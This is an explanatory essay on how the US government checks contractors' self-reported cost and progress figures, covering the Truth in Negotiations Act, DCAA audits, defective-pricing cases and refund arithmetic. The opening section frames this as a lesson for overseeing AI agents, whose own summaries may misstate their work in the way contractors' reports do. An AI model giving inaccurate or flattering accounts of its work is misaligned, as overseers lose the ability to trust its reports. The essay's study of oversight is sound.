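# Overseeing contractors through their own reports: the Truth in Negotiations Act, earned value management and what they imply for AI agents

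## Why buyers depend on the seller's own figures

The United States government buys its weapons and other complex goods and services from firms that know far more than it does about what the work costs and how well it is going. Two sets of rules are meant to make those firms' own figures usable. The Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA), a 1962 law now named the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data statute, requires certain contractors to disclose and certify the facts behind a price before the government agrees to it. Under earned value management, contractors report during the work how much of the plan they have finished and at what cost. Both depend on self-reports, which are accounts of work from the party doing it.

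People who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, depend on the agents' reports in a similar way. An agent's own summary is often the easiest account of its work to get, and sometimes the only one anybody reads. These overseers can learn from defense contracting, where buyers have more than sixty years of experience with reports written by people who stood to gain from what they reported.

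### One possible supplier

Most buyers judge a price by comparing it with other prices. Procurement officials call this price analysis, and it doesn't require knowing the seller's costs. If three firms offer the same truck, competition helps keep their prices down, and the buyer can compare the offers. In a sole-source contract, the government buys from one supplier without competing offers, so it can't make that comparison. For many weapons, it also can't check what other customers paid, because the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) may be the only customer.

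The alternative is cost analysis, which means judging a price by examining the seller's costs and profit. The seller knows how many hours the last batch took and what its subcontractors have quoted, but the buyer learns these things only if the seller discloses them or an auditor examines the seller's books. The watchdog group POGO gave Congress an example (POGO 2022). More than 95 percent of the deals under review with the parts supplier TransDigm fell below the value at which the law then required certified data, and officials had almost no way to tell whether the prices were fair.

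Buyers often come to depend on one supplier after a competition. Several firms bid to develop an aircraft, one wins, and ten years later only the winner has the drawings, tooling and trained workforce to build it. Federal law lets agencies treat the original supplier of highly specialized equipment as the only source for follow-on contracts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) reports that the federal government awarded almost $278 billion in contracts without full and open competition in fiscal year 2025. That was 35 percent of the total, and the share has stayed between 31 and 38 percent since 2015. For nearly three quarters of the money spent under the legal exceptions to competition, agencies said that only one responsible source existed. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) counts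 7,294 companies that received at least 90 percent of their unclassified Army, Navy or Air Force money without competition. Spending with them rose 57 percent in a year, to $97 billion.

These figures somewhat overstate how often only one supplier is possible, because the agency itself decides that there is only one. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which the Department of Labor treated the incumbent as the only capable firm and awarded it a contract before the deadline for rivals to show that they could do the work. A rival protested and won. Even so, a competitor that nobody invited doesn't help the official who has to agree a price.

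### What each kind of contract rewards

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sorts contracts into two broad families, fixed-price and cost-reimbursement, by how much responsibility the contractor takes for the cost of the work (*16.101 General*). Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the contractor takes all of it. *Contract Types* (Manuel 2014) explains that if costs run over, the firm generally has to finish at a loss or default. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs, up to a total set in the contract, and usually adds a fee. Incentive contracts lie in between and tie the contractor's profit partly to cost or performance.

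Fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts give a seller different reasons to distort its figures. Suppose a sole-source seller expects a job to cost $90 million, and the parties set profit at 10 percent of the estimated cost. An honest estimate brings $9 million of profit under either kind of contract. Suppose the seller instead persuades the buyer that the job will cost $100 million. A fixed price of $110 million then leaves the seller with $20 million of profit, $11 million more than the honest estimate would have brought. Under cost reimbursement with a fixed fee, the buyer repays the $90 million the seller spent, and the inflated estimate raises the fee by only $1 million, to $10 million.

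A low estimate hurts the seller under a fixed price but can help it under cost reimbursement. Suppose the seller expects to spend $130 million but estimates $100 million. At a fixed price of $110 million, it loses $20 million. Under cost reimbursement, it recovers the full $130 million if the buyer agrees to raise the contract's limit, and it also keeps a $10 million fee. An honest estimate would have brought a $13 million fee, but the seller is still better off with the low estimate if the honest one would have led the buyer to drop the project.

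The motives persist after the contract is signed. A firm on a fixed-price contract keeps what it saves, but it has reason to keep quiet about the savings because the buyer will base the price of the next batch on the costs of this one. A firm on a cost-reimbursement contract has reason to make progress look good for as long as bad news might bring cancellation. These motives are not evidence of how firms behave, but an overseer can tell from them which direction of error to look for.

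Fixed prices put the risk of overruns on the contractor. Manuel points out that the regulation tells officials to keep contractors' risk reasonable, partly because firms that have to carry too much may stop selling to the government. Nor can anyone confidently price an aircraft that hasn't been designed yet. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of April 30, nonetheless makes fixed prices the default. Officials have to justify any other type of contract in writing, and the head of the Department of Defense, or a delegate, has to approve any above $100 million. The approval rule exempts research and pre-production development for major systems. So cost reimbursement is likely to survive where costs are hardest to foresee, while more sole-source buying moves to fixed-price contracts, where an inflated estimate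 earns the seller the most.

### The officials and agencies

The contracting officer agrees the price. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-1 Authority*, only contracting officers can enter into, administer or end a contract on the government's behalf, within limits they receive in writing. They must also decide for themselves whether the offered price is reasonable, with advice from auditors and engineers.

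Two agencies inside the Department do most of the checking. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) audits contractors' prices, costs and accounting systems. It is under the Department's comptroller, the chief financial officer, so its auditors do not work for the officials who buy. DCAA says it oversees about 9,000 contractors and examined $788.4 billion in 2025. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) administers contracts after award, with staff at the contractors' own plants, and reviews contractors' earned value systems. It has long reported to the official in charge of acquisition. According to the agency's *About DCMA*, about 9,200 employees manage more than 300,000 contracts, or over thirty each, which is too many for them to verify every figure at its source.

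The Inspector General of the Department of Defense investigates fraud and waste and oversees the Department's auditors, including DCAA. The office keeps the Secretary of Defense and Congress informed and can subpoena documents. *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, in the U.S. Code, limits the office's independence by allowing the Secretary to stop an audit that needs access to intelligence, operational plans or certain other sensitive matters, if national security requires it. The Secretary must then give Congress the reasons.

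The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is outside the Department. It audits and investigates for Congress, which chooses the subjects but does not decide the findings. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her, according to GAO's own account of its independence (GAO, 2025).

### Before the price and during the work

TINA and earned value management deal with different stages of the same purchase.

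| | Certified cost or pricing data | Earned value reports |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's question | What will this cost? | How far along is it, and what will it cost in the end? |
| When | Before the parties agree the price | Repeatedly, during the work |
| What the contractor supplies | The facts behind its proposal, with a certificate | The budgeted cost of finished work, the actual cost, and a forecast of the final cost |
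| Main safeguard | Refunds and penalties for defective data | Government reviews of the contractor's reporting system |

The first regime covers only facts. The U.S. Code, in *Truthful Cost or Pricing Data (Truth in Negotiations)*, defines cost or pricing data as facts that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the negotiation significantly. This excludes a contractor's judgements but includes the facts behind them. If the last batch of radars took 800 hours each, the contractor has to disclose that. Its estimate that the next batch will take 1,000 hours each is a judgement, which the buyer has to dispute in negotiation. An earned value report contains much more judgement. The forecast of final cost is a judgement, and the claim that a half-written piece of software is 60 percent complete often is too.

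### Error, optimism and deliberate misstatement

A self-report can be wrong in three ways. An error is an unintended mistake, such as copying a supplier's quote from last year when this year's is already in the file. Optimism is a sincere forecast biased toward good news. A deliberate misstatement is a figure its author knows to be false or misleading.

The reason a seller's figures were wrong may not affect the refund. Pricing is defective if inaccurate, incomplete or out-of-date data raised the price, and Neenan (2023), in *Department of Defense Contract Pricing*, notes that not all such cases are fraudulent. Some audits do turn into fraud cases, which the Department of Justice then takes over. The reason matters a great deal for oversight, however, because error, optimism and lying need very different remedies. Better bookkeeping reduces error but does nothing about lying, and the threat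 of prosecution will not make a sincere optimist forecast better.

Honest errors should fall on both sides, some in the seller's favor and some against it. If nearly all of a firm's mistakes raise the price, chance is a poor explanation, but the pattern proves little else. A firm that looks for and corrects only the mistakes that hurt it will produce the same one-sided record without anyone lying.

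Distinguishing optimism from misstatement requires evidence of what the contractor believed at the time. The strongest evidence is what it did for its own purposes, such as its internal budgets, staffing plans, supplier orders and management forecasts. A firm that told the buyer to expect a final cost of $100 million and planned for the same amount was probably just wrong, but if its managers were planning for $130 million, it has to explain the difference. Dates also matter, because a contractor cannot have withheld a quote that it received after the parties agreed on the price.

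The final cost alone is weak evidence, because a project can overrun when the first estimate was dishonest, when it was hopeful, or when the buyer changed the design halfway. Competition doesn't remove the difficulty. Levenson (2014), in *To Compete or Not to Compete*, observes that a real innovation is hard to tell apart from an over-optimistic cost estimate, especially when sellers must name a price before developing the product. A firm with a cheaper method and a firm that is too optimistic about its costs may then submit the same bid.

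### The number, the system and the checker

Government checks work at three levels. An auditor can check a number by comparing a proposed labor cost with payroll records, or a claim of finished work with the hardware on the factory floor. In 2025 DCAA examined $174 billion in price proposals and took exception to $10 billion, about 6 percent. The contracting officer still has to settle each objection with the contractor, so the $10 billion is not a measure of money saved.

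Auditors cannot test every number, so they also check the systems that produce the numbers, meaning the contractor's procedures and software for estimating, accounting, billing or tracking progress. GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2008) describes how DCAA uses its opinion of these systems to decide how much testing to do on individual proposals and costs. A good opinion of the billing system can also let a firm collect payment without prior review of its invoices. If DCAA mistakenly approves a bad system, the system stays in use and auditors look less closely at what it produces. The Department is reconsidering these requirements. In August 2026 its acquisition chief and acting comptroller invited the contractors subject to the data and audit rules for business systems to suggest ways of streamlining them, as Vergun (2026) reports in *War Department Releases Open Letter to Defense Industry Stakeholders*.

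Auditors' work also has to be checked. Rogerson (1994), in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process*, treats defense buying as a set of incentive problems, some between the government and its suppliers and others within the government. Auditors answer to supervisors, work to deadlines and deal with contractors who object to their drafts. When GAO followed up complaints about 14 DCAA audits, it found that the working papers did not adequately support the conclusions of any of them. Because GAO looked at those audits in response to complaints, the result is weak evidence of how common the failure was, but it shows that an official audit opinion can be unreliable. The Inspector General has to conduct or approve regular outside reviews of the Department's audit agencies, and Congress receives the names of any that fail or fall behind schedule. Audit institutions in other countries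 review GAO in a similar way, and it passed the latest review in 2023.

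## Obtaining certified cost data before a price is agreed

In ordinary bargaining, a seller may keep its costs private. The Truth in Negotiations Act ended that for many firms that sell to the Department of Defense. Before 1962, GAO auditors had examined contractors' books after negotiations and reported to Congress that the government had overpaid on some contracts because the contractors had lower or newer cost figures than the ones they presented. Congress passed the Act so that negotiators in sole-source deals could see the cost data behind the seller's proposal, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Raytheon Agrees to Pay Over $950 Million in Connection with Defective Pricing* (2024).

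The law is now sections 3701 to 3708 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Section 3701 defines the data, and section 3702 sets out who must submit and certify them. The rest cover exceptions, smaller contracts, other information the buyer may need, refunds, penalties and the government's right to examine a contractor's records. A firm must submit certified data when it is negotiating a contract for which the buyer expects only one bid and the price will exceed a threshold. The amended text in PolicyRisk's *§3702 Required Cost or Pricing Data and Certification* sets that threshold at $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026. The law also covers many subcontracts and large price changes to existing contracts.

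The prudent-buyer test in section 3701 applies regardless of what the particular seller thought important or whether it used the fact in its estimate. Under the Act, a payroll record can also be cost or pricing data before anyone certifies it. The purchasing rules once defined cost or pricing data as certified data, and the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Definition of Cost or Pricing Data* (2010) records that this caused confusion about how much information a contracting officer could request.

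### From the request to the handshake

Since March 16, 2026, contracting officers at the Department of Defense have used a rewritten Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, under the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026). In the rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, the procedure starts with the request for proposals, in which the officer must state whether the seller has to provide certified data, what other data the government needs and what access it wants to the seller's records. The seller may then request an exception. Officers must get enough data to establish a fair and reasonable price, but no more.

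The seller then submits a proposal that breaks its price down by type of cost. For materials, the proposal lists each item with its source, quantity and price, and gives the basis for the price, such as a supplier's quote or an old invoice. For labor, it shows hours and pay rates over time. The seller must also explain how it got from known data to its estimates, and state any contingencies, which are sums added in case something goes wrong. An index lists all the certified data submitted with the proposal, and the seller must keep adding to it until the parties agree on the price. By submitting the proposal, the seller gives the government the right to examine the records behind it at any time before award.

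If the buying office doesn't have enough information to judge the price, the contracting officer should ask for help from engineers, who can examine whether the job needs the proposed hours and materials, and from DCAA, which can audit the costs. The auditor decides how deep the audit goes and is the only official with general access to the seller's books. Auditors may discuss facts with the seller, but they need the officer's consent to share their conclusions, because these would reveal part of the government's bargaining position. If the seller withholds essential records and refuses again when the officer asks for them, the officer must withhold the award and refer the matter to a higher authority.

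Before bargaining begins, the officer sets objectives for cost and profit. The two sides don't have to agree on each cost, since the total price matters most. An officer who accepts 900 hours of labor where the auditor recommended 850 may still get a good deal if the seller accepts less for materials. But the officer should record the reasons for departing from a significant audit recommendation. An officer who learns during the talks that some of the data are wrong must tell the seller at once, even if the correction would raise the price.

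The data must be accurate, complete and current on the date of the handshake, the trade's term for the parties' agreement on price. Some figures, such as overhead costs, only become available when the accountants close the books for the month, so the parties may agree on an earlier cutoff date for them.

### The last search and the certificate

After the two sides agree on a price, the seller signs a Certificate of Current Cost or Pricing Data. The signer states that "to the best of my knowledge and belief" the data submitted are "accurate, complete, and current" as of the date of the price agreement. The form has separate blanks for that date and the date of signing, and the two dates should be close together.

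Despite the words about knowledge and belief, the firm remains responsible for wrong data if it had information reasonably available that showed the error, even if its negotiators knew nothing about it. The regulation treats data anywhere in the firm as reasonably available when they concern matters significant to the firm's management and to the government. A buyer's inbox or a foreman's time sheets may therefore contain facts that the negotiators should have disclosed.

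This is why contractors make a final search, called a sweep, before they sign the certificate. They ask purchasing, production and accounting whether they have newer data than the proposal contains. Suppose the parties agree on a price on March 5, and on March 9 the sweep turns up a supplier's quote that is $400,000 lower than the one in the proposal. If the quote reached the purchasing department on March 2, the agreed price was based on out-of-date data, but if it arrived on March 6, the certificate doesn't cover it.

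Before the March 2026 rewrite, the Department's guidance, *PGI 215.406-2 Certificate of current cost or pricing data*, gave officers two ways to handle data that arrived after the parties had agreed on a price. They could tell the seller in writing that nobody would review the data until after award, and then pursue any refund. Or they could treat the price agreement as void, reopen negotiations and ask for a new certificate. The first option avoids a delay, but the government may knowingly sign at too high a price and have to recover the money later.

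The same guidance asked for the certificate before award, and preferably within five days of the agreement on price. Officers were to refuse a certificate that the seller had extended to cover data submitted after that agreement. Otherwise a firm could negotiate with old figures, submit the new ones after the price was agreed, and still sign a certificate that was literally true. If a firm repeatedly submitted data late, the officer could refer it to DCAA, which would consider the problem when reviewing how the firm prepares estimates.

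### Facts and judgements

The certificate, like the statute, distinguishes facts from judgements, so the seller does not certify that its estimates of future costs will prove correct. The older *15.406-2 Certificate of Current Cost or Pricing Data* made this distinction, and the rewritten version of the regulation uses the same words.

Sellers must certify facts but not estimates, because nobody can honestly certify that a job will take 1,000 hours. If a seller had to refund the difference whenever it used fewer hours, it would gain nothing by working efficiently, and a fixed price would limit its profit but not its losses. The regulation therefore forbids contracting officers to reprice a contract just because the seller earned more than it forecast. A seller can still disclose every fact truthfully and pad the estimate, but the buyer can see those facts and use them to dispute the estimate.

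Many records mix facts with judgements. *Other Contract Audit Assignments*, a chapter of DCAA's audit manual, addresses this problem under the heading of judgement intertwined with facts. Five examples show where difficulties arise.

A contractor might use one supplier's price of $10,000 for a part in its proposal when another supplier has offered the part for $8,000. The lower offer is a fact, even if the contractor doesn't intend to accept it. An older federal pricing guide, *2.0 Chapter Introduction*, lists vendor quotations among the data that sellers have to provide. The contractor may believe that the cheaper supplier will deliver late or make bad parts. It can use that judgement to defend the higher figure, but not to justify leaving out the quote. Federal training material from the FAI treats a failure to submit available evaluations of supplier quotes as a sign of defective data.

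Management decisions are harder to classify. Suppose a firm's executives have a plan to close an old plant, which would cut overhead, and the board will vote on it next month. The plan's existence, the scheduled vote and any actual costs the planners collected are facts, but the closure is not yet one. The firm must disclose these facts if a prudent buyer would expect them to affect the price significantly. A rough idea from one manager probably wouldn't meet that test, while a finished plan with the chief executive's support probably would. The pricing guide includes information on management decisions that could significantly affect costs, but this doesn't settle when a proposal becomes a decision.

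The Department asks for more when a contractor proposes forward pricing rates, which are labor and overhead rates used in many contracts. On the Department's 2026 checklist, the contractor states whether it has disclosed known or anticipated changes that could materially affect the rates, such as cost-cutting initiatives, reorganizations and plant closures. A firm that answers honestly can't wait for a board vote before disclosing such a plan. The certificate for each later contract that uses the rates also covers the data supporting them.

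Labor hours from a finished production lot are the clearest example of data a contractor must disclose, even if it thinks the result was a fluke. The contractor can still argue that the next lot will take longer because its most experienced workers have since retired. In the case settled in 2024, the defense contractor Raytheon admitted failing to disclose data on labor and material costs for weapons systems and labor costs for staffing a radar station.

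The duty to disclose is less clear for a lot still in production. Inside Government Contracts' *With Potential New TINA Audits on the Horizon* (2020) describes a dispute in which the Army argued that Alloy Surfaces, a manufacturer, should have disclosed data from an order in progress when it negotiated the next one. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which decides disputes over defense contracts, rejected the claim. It held that a contractor's estimates and managerial judgements about its performance are not cost or pricing data, even if they are made near the end of production and prove correct.

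That ruling makes sense because calculating hours per unit for half-finished work requires judgement. Time sheets may show that 30,000 hours have been worked so far, but someone has to judge how many radars' worth of work those hours have completed. If the answer is 30, each radar takes 1,000 hours, and if it is 40, each takes 750. The statute still covers the facts behind a judgement, so a contractor would be unwise to treat the ruling as permission to withhold the time sheets.

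Forecasts of learning also combine recorded facts with a judgement. Workers get faster as they repeat a task, and estimators often assume that the hours per unit fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Suppose the 25th radar took 1,000 hours, the 50th took 900 and the 100th took 810, a fall of 10 percent with each doubling. If that trend continued, the 200th radar would take 729 hours, but the contractor may forecast that learning has stopped and propose 810. It has to disclose the recorded hours, and the pricing guide also lists trends in unit cost associated with labor efficiency. The buyer can use these to draw the curve and ask why the contractor expects it to flatten, but the contractor doesn't certify that forecast.

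The line leaves an important gap because, under the Alloy Surfaces decision, a contractor need not certify its private forecasts, even though they are some of the best evidence of what it believed. A firm could propose 810 hours while its production manager planned for 729. The contractor must disclose facts without being asked, but the government has to look for a discrepancy like this itself. It can do so before award by using its right to examine records or by asking for other data. The checklist for forward pricing rates, for example, includes a question about how the figures behind the proposed rates reconcile with the contractor's operating budgets and long-range plans.

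### Handing over files and disclosing facts

To satisfy the law, a contractor must either submit its data or identify them specifically in writing. Under the proposal instructions in *FAR Overhaul*, making books and records available without identifying what is in them does not count as submitting data. When newer data appear, the contractor must submit them promptly and show how they relate to the proposal.

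Suppose a contractor gives an auditor access to a shared drive with 40,000 documents, one of which is the $8,000 quote. The contractor knows which document matters, or can find out by asking its purchasing staff. The auditor has a deadline and doesn't know the quote exists. If access alone counted as disclosure, a firm could hide an awkward fact among thousands of harmless ones. A short note would disclose it: "Supplier B quoted $8,000 for part 17 on March 2; see file 2,311. This is below the price on page 12 of our proposal."

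Under the rule, a contractor that did nothing to point out a defect in its data can still owe a refund, even if the contracting officer should have noticed the defect. The result may differ if officials found the defect and took it into account, because a refund also depends on how far the government relied on the defective data.

### Data from subcontractors

A prime contractor, the firm that deals directly with the government, may spend much of the contract price on parts and work from other firms. A subcontractor whose price is above the threshold must generally submit certified data if the prime contractor and every firm between them had to do so. It sends the data to the prime contractor, which must analyze them before awarding the subcontract.

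The prime contractor includes its analysis in its own proposal. For subcontracts of at least $20 million, it must also submit the subcontractor's data or have the subcontractor send them to the government. The same usually applies to smaller subcontracts that exceed both the general threshold and 10 percent of the prime contractor's proposed price. If several firms are competing for the same work, the prime contractor need only submit data from the firm most likely to win. It must keep those data up to date until the price is agreed, and the government can reduce the prime contractor's own price if they prove defective.

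The government thus relies partly on the prime contractor to check the subcontractor, and the prime contractor's interests change during the purchase. Before it agrees on a fixed price with the government, a high subcontract estimate helps it by raising its own estimated costs and the profit calculated on them. After they agree, it keeps whatever it saves by bargaining the subcontractor down. If a subcontractor quotes $30 million and settles for $26 million a month after the price is agreed, the prime contractor gains $4 million. This may be honest bargaining, but if the subcontractor had already offered $26 million before the price was agreed, the prime contractor had to disclose the offer.

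### What the officer must still do with true data

The regulation states that a signed certificate is no substitute for analyzing the proposal. The officer still has to judge what the work should cost if the contractor runs it with reasonable economy and efficiency. A price based on accurate data can be unreasonable because the data may include waste. If the last lot took 800 hours per radar because workers spent 150 of them waiting for parts, the 800 is correct, but the officer must make sure that the next price doesn't include the same delay.

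Officers can compare each cost with earlier actual costs, previous estimates and figures from the government's own engineers. They must also look for data that seem to be missing, and try to obtain them or allow for their absence. They must then check the total by price analysis, because each cost in a proposal can look reasonable even when the total is more than the government paid for something similar.

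For major systems, the Department can go further with a should-cost review. A team of auditors, engineers and pricing specialists examines the contractor's workforce, methods and equipment, without assuming that past costs were efficient. The regulation recommends considering a review for sole-source production when costs have been rising and more large orders are likely. The review also requires enough time and skilled people, which the Department may not have for an ordinary purchase.

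After the negotiation, the officer writes a memorandum on how the parties reached the price. It records how far the officer relied on the certified data, which items the officer recognized as defective, and what the officer did about them. This record matters if someone later finds that the contractor left something out.

A contractor can disclose every cost truthfully and still insist on a profit that the officer considers too high, because disclosure doesn't give the officer another supplier. The officer may then explore whether the government could develop an alternative source. If that fails, the officer must refer the contract to a higher official and record what happened.

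## Proving that a price was defective and working out the refund

The record of a negotiation may not be needed for years. Then an auditor might find, for example, that a contractor priced a part at $4.0 million from one supplier's quote when its purchasing staff already had another for $3.4 million. The contracting officer can reduce the price and demand the money back. If the contractor appeals to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, the government must show that its claim is more likely true than not.

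### Five points to prove

After a GAO audit in 1965, the Department gave DCAA the job of regularly auditing contracts for defective pricing. DCAA (2025) requires its auditors to establish five points:

1. The information is cost or pricing data.
2. Accurate, complete and current data existed before the price agreement, and the contractor could reasonably have obtained them.
3. The contractor did not disclose these data to the contracting officer or the officer's representatives, and those officials did not actually know about them or their significance.
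4. The government relied on the defective data in the negotiation.
5. That reliance raised the price.

The certificate doesn't list any amounts, so the auditor has to reconstruct what the contractor certified. The auditor starts with the contractor's last proposal before negotiations began and adjusts it for later data if the contractor explained how the data affected the proposal. The auditor then compares the result with the facts the contractor had when the parties agreed on the price, and treats each difference as a possible defect.

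The $3.4 million quotation easily meets the first two requirements, because it is a fact and the supplier's email shows when it arrived. Contractors' own analyses are harder to classify. A firm doesn't have to analyze its data for the government, but it has to disclose any analysis it has already done that the government can't reproduce from the raw figures.

Whether the contractor disclosed the quotation can depend on whom it told. An engineer or auditor helping to evaluate the proposal counts as the contracting officer's representative. An auditor who finished that work months ago normally doesn't, but must immediately pass any relevant data to the officer. The contractor can disclose data on overhead costs to the office that sets its overhead rates, even if that office takes no part in the negotiation.

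Courts make it easier for the government to prove reliance and a higher price by presuming that defective data raised the price by the amount of the defect plus the related overhead and profit. The contracting officer doesn't have to reconstruct the negotiations unless the contractor produces evidence that the data made no difference.

A prime contractor owes the refund for a subcontractor's defective data even if it didn't know about the defect. But if the rules didn't require the prime contractor to pass those data to the government, officials may struggle to prove that they relied on the data. DCAA therefore tells auditors to check for reliance early, before they spend time on a claim that will fail.

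The government also faces two deadlines. Its right to examine the contractor's records ends three years after final payment. The contracting officer must issue a decision within six years of when the government first had enough information to make a claim, which is no later than the date of the audit report.

### The defenses

The U.S. Code bars four defenses. A contractor can't argue that the government would have paid the same price because the contractor was the only source or had the stronger bargaining position. It also can't argue that the contracting officer should have noticed the defect, that the parties agreed only on a total and not on the cost of each item, or that it never signed a certificate.

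The bar on the bargaining-power argument matters most in sole-source buying. Without it, the firms the Act was written for could argue that they would have refused any lower price. That argument once worked for a contractor called Universal Restoration, which had overstated its overhead rate but kept its money because it showed that it would not have accepted less. That case arose under an older version of the law, and Congress wrote the present rules on defenses in 1986.

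Although a contractor cannot defend itself by blaming the contracting officer, it can still avoid owing a refund if it shows that the officer found the $3.4 million quotation and understood what it meant.

The statute allows one defense, that the government did not rely on the defective data. Congress considered removing it in 1986, when the Department's deputy inspector general proposed that courts always presume reliance, whatever the contractor could prove. Congress rejected the proposal and wrote the defense into the law, as Judge Clevenger recounts in *Michael W. Wynne, Secretary of the Air Force v. United Technologies Corporation* (2006).

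That case shows how much the defense can cost the government. In August 1983 Pratt & Whitney, part of United Technologies, sent the Air Force a proposal for fighter engines, which the Air Force audited. In December the company made its final offer, and the Air Force accepted it for the first year of the contract. The Air Force later claimed a refund of roughly $300 million because of defective data.

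The board of contract appeals first found that some of the company's undisclosed mistakes had raised the price but others had lowered it by more, so the government recovered nothing. The company still asked the board to reconsider whether the Air Force had relied on the data, and the board then found that no government official had reviewed the cost data in the December offer before the award. The official who wrote the award record could not remember reading any. In later years, the Air Force compared revised offers from Pratt & Whitney and a competitor before buying, so competition had set those prices. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed with the board in 2006, 23 years after the offers.

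The Department of Justice also sued over the same contract under the False Claims Act, which covers knowing or reckless fraud against the government. According to Judge Sutton of the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, Pratt & Whitney made false statements while competing with GE for the work. But the false statements did not prove that the government had overpaid, and the court reversed a $657 million damages award because the government had not proved any loss, as the law firm Wiley explains in *The Sixth Circuit Deals a $657 Million Reminder*.

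Reliance was also decisive in the Alloy Surfaces dispute, in which the board refused to treat estimates made during production as certified data. The Army wanted the company to raise its output of helicopter decoy flares from about 37,000 a month to 80,000. The company based its April 2006 proposal on older orders. By the time the parties agreed on a price that September, it had finished an order using new automated machines, but it did not disclose the data from that order. The agreed price assumed 0.97 hours of labor per flare, while the automated order took 0.61. According to Judge Woodrow's opinion in *Alloy Surfaces Company, Inc* (2020), DCAA recommended a price cut of $12.6 million, based on an average of five orders. The Army demanded $15.9 million, based on the automated order alone.

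The Army recovered nothing. Its engineers had approved the machines and knew that they saved labor. The engineers accepted the older figures because the company was about to open two new plants and hire 234 people, and they expected some inefficiency at first. The missing data came from the old plant and could not have shown how the new ones would perform. The board also required the Army to explain specifically how it would have used the data to get a lower price, and the Army couldn't.

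The contracting officer knew when she agreed to the price that the data from the automated order were missing. According to Inside Government Contracts, she testified that she had assumed the government could recover any overpayment later. The board replied that the refund clause is not a way to reprice a contract after award. Her position was weaker than that of an officer who learns of new data only after agreeing to the price.

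Judging by the main cases of 2025, recent decisions have not changed these rules much. Prince, Ramish and Johnson discuss three decisions in *The Most Important Cost And Pricing Cases Of 2025—Part 1* and two more in *The Most Important Cost And Pricing Cases Of 2025—Part 2*, and none of the five is about defective pricing.

A good argument for the reliance defense is that a refund should return what the government lost, and data that nobody used cost it nothing. The defense also gives officials a reason to read the data they request. But it lets a contractor that submitted false data keep the money because an official was careless or short of time. Janice Muskopf, a former contracting officer who settled defective pricing cases, points out that reliance can be indirect. If the officer used an audit or a government estimate that drew on the contractor's data, the government relied on those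 data. An officer without time to read every quotation can still protect the government's claim by using such an audit and recording that use in the memorandum.

### Working out the refund

The standard contract clause, *Price Reduction for Defective Certified Cost or Pricing Data* (2011), covers both negotiated prices and reimbursable costs. If officials forget to include it in a contract that requires it, the contractor must still obey it.

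In the example, the contractor certified the $4.0 million quotation even though it had the one for $3.4 million. The government overpaid by more than the $600,000 difference, because the contractor calculated its overhead and profit on the higher figure. Suppose overhead is 20 percent of direct cost, profit is 10 percent of total cost, and the contractor proves that it mistakenly left $100,000 of labor out of the same proposal.

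| | Overstated quotation | Understated labor |
|---|---|---|
| Error in direct cost | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| With 20% overhead | $720,000 | $120,000 |
| With 10% profit | $792,000 | $132,000 |

Without the labor mistake, the refund would be $792,000. The contractor may subtract the $132,000 as an offset, which leaves $660,000.

To claim an offset, the contractor must certify that it is entitled to one and prove that the correct labor data existed before the price agreement and that it did not submit them. The government can defeat the claim by proving that the price would not have risen even with the correct data. An offset must come from the same pricing action, such as the original contract or one change to it. It can't exceed the overstatement, so it can reduce the refund to zero but can't raise the contract price.

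The contractor also loses the offset if it knew when it signed the certificate that the labor figure was too low. Otherwise a firm could plant understatements in its proposal and reveal them only if an auditor found the overstatements.

The calculation is harder when the parties agreed only on a total. Suppose the contractor proposed $50 million and accepted $47 million. The contractor may argue that the $3 million cut already removed the excess for the part. DCAA doesn't accept this argument unless the government's records show what value the officer gave the part. If the memorandum shows that the officer allowed $3.8 million for it, the error is $400,000, and the refund before any offset falls to $528,000.

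The contractor also owes interest from the date of each overpayment until it repays the money, at the rate the Treasury sets for taxes. If the government overpaid the $660,000 on a single day and got it back three years later, simple interest at 7 percent would add $138,600, for a total of $798,600.

A firm that knowingly submits defective data owes a penalty equal to the overpayment. Suppose the firm's managers knew about both the cheaper quotation and the missing labor when they signed. The firm would lose the offset, so it would owe $792,000, plus a $792,000 penalty and $166,320 in interest. The total of about $1.75 million is more than twice what the honest firm owes.

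### When cheating still pays

These remedies may still be too weak to deter a firm that cares only about money. Suppose cheating brings a gain of *G*, and the government catches the firm with probability *p*. If the firm only has to repay what it gained, it keeps *G* when it escapes and breaks even when caught. Its expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G*, which is positive unless detection is certain, when it is zero.

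With a penalty equal to its gain, a firm that the government catches pays 2*G* and ends up *G* worse off than if it had been honest. Its expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pG*, or (1 − 2*p*)*G*, so cheating loses money on average only if *p* is above 1/2. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover triple damages. The firm then pays 3*G*, its expected gain is (1 − 3*p*)*G*, and cheating loses money on average only if *p* is above 1/3. In general, if a firm pays *k* times its gain when caught, it expects to lose by cheating only if the chance of being caught is above 1/*k*.

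This calculation assumes that the firm cares only about its average result, that its gain equals the government's loss, and that interest only makes up for the delay. It leaves out legal costs, criminal fines, lost reputation and the risk that the government will bar the firm from future contracts. These can matter more than the refund to a company that sells mainly to the Department. The calculation also treats the firm as one person, although the manager who hides a quotation may get a bonus this year and leave before the audit.

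The most important simplification is treating *p* as a single chance, because catching a firm takes several steps. DCAA has to select the contract, the auditor has to find the defect, and the government has to prove its case. As an invented example, if the chances of these were 1 in 5, 1 in 2 and 3 in 5, *p* would be only 6 percent, and a firm would have to pay almost 17 times its gain before cheating lost it money on average. Even when each step is likely to succeed, the firm can still have a good chance of keeping the money.

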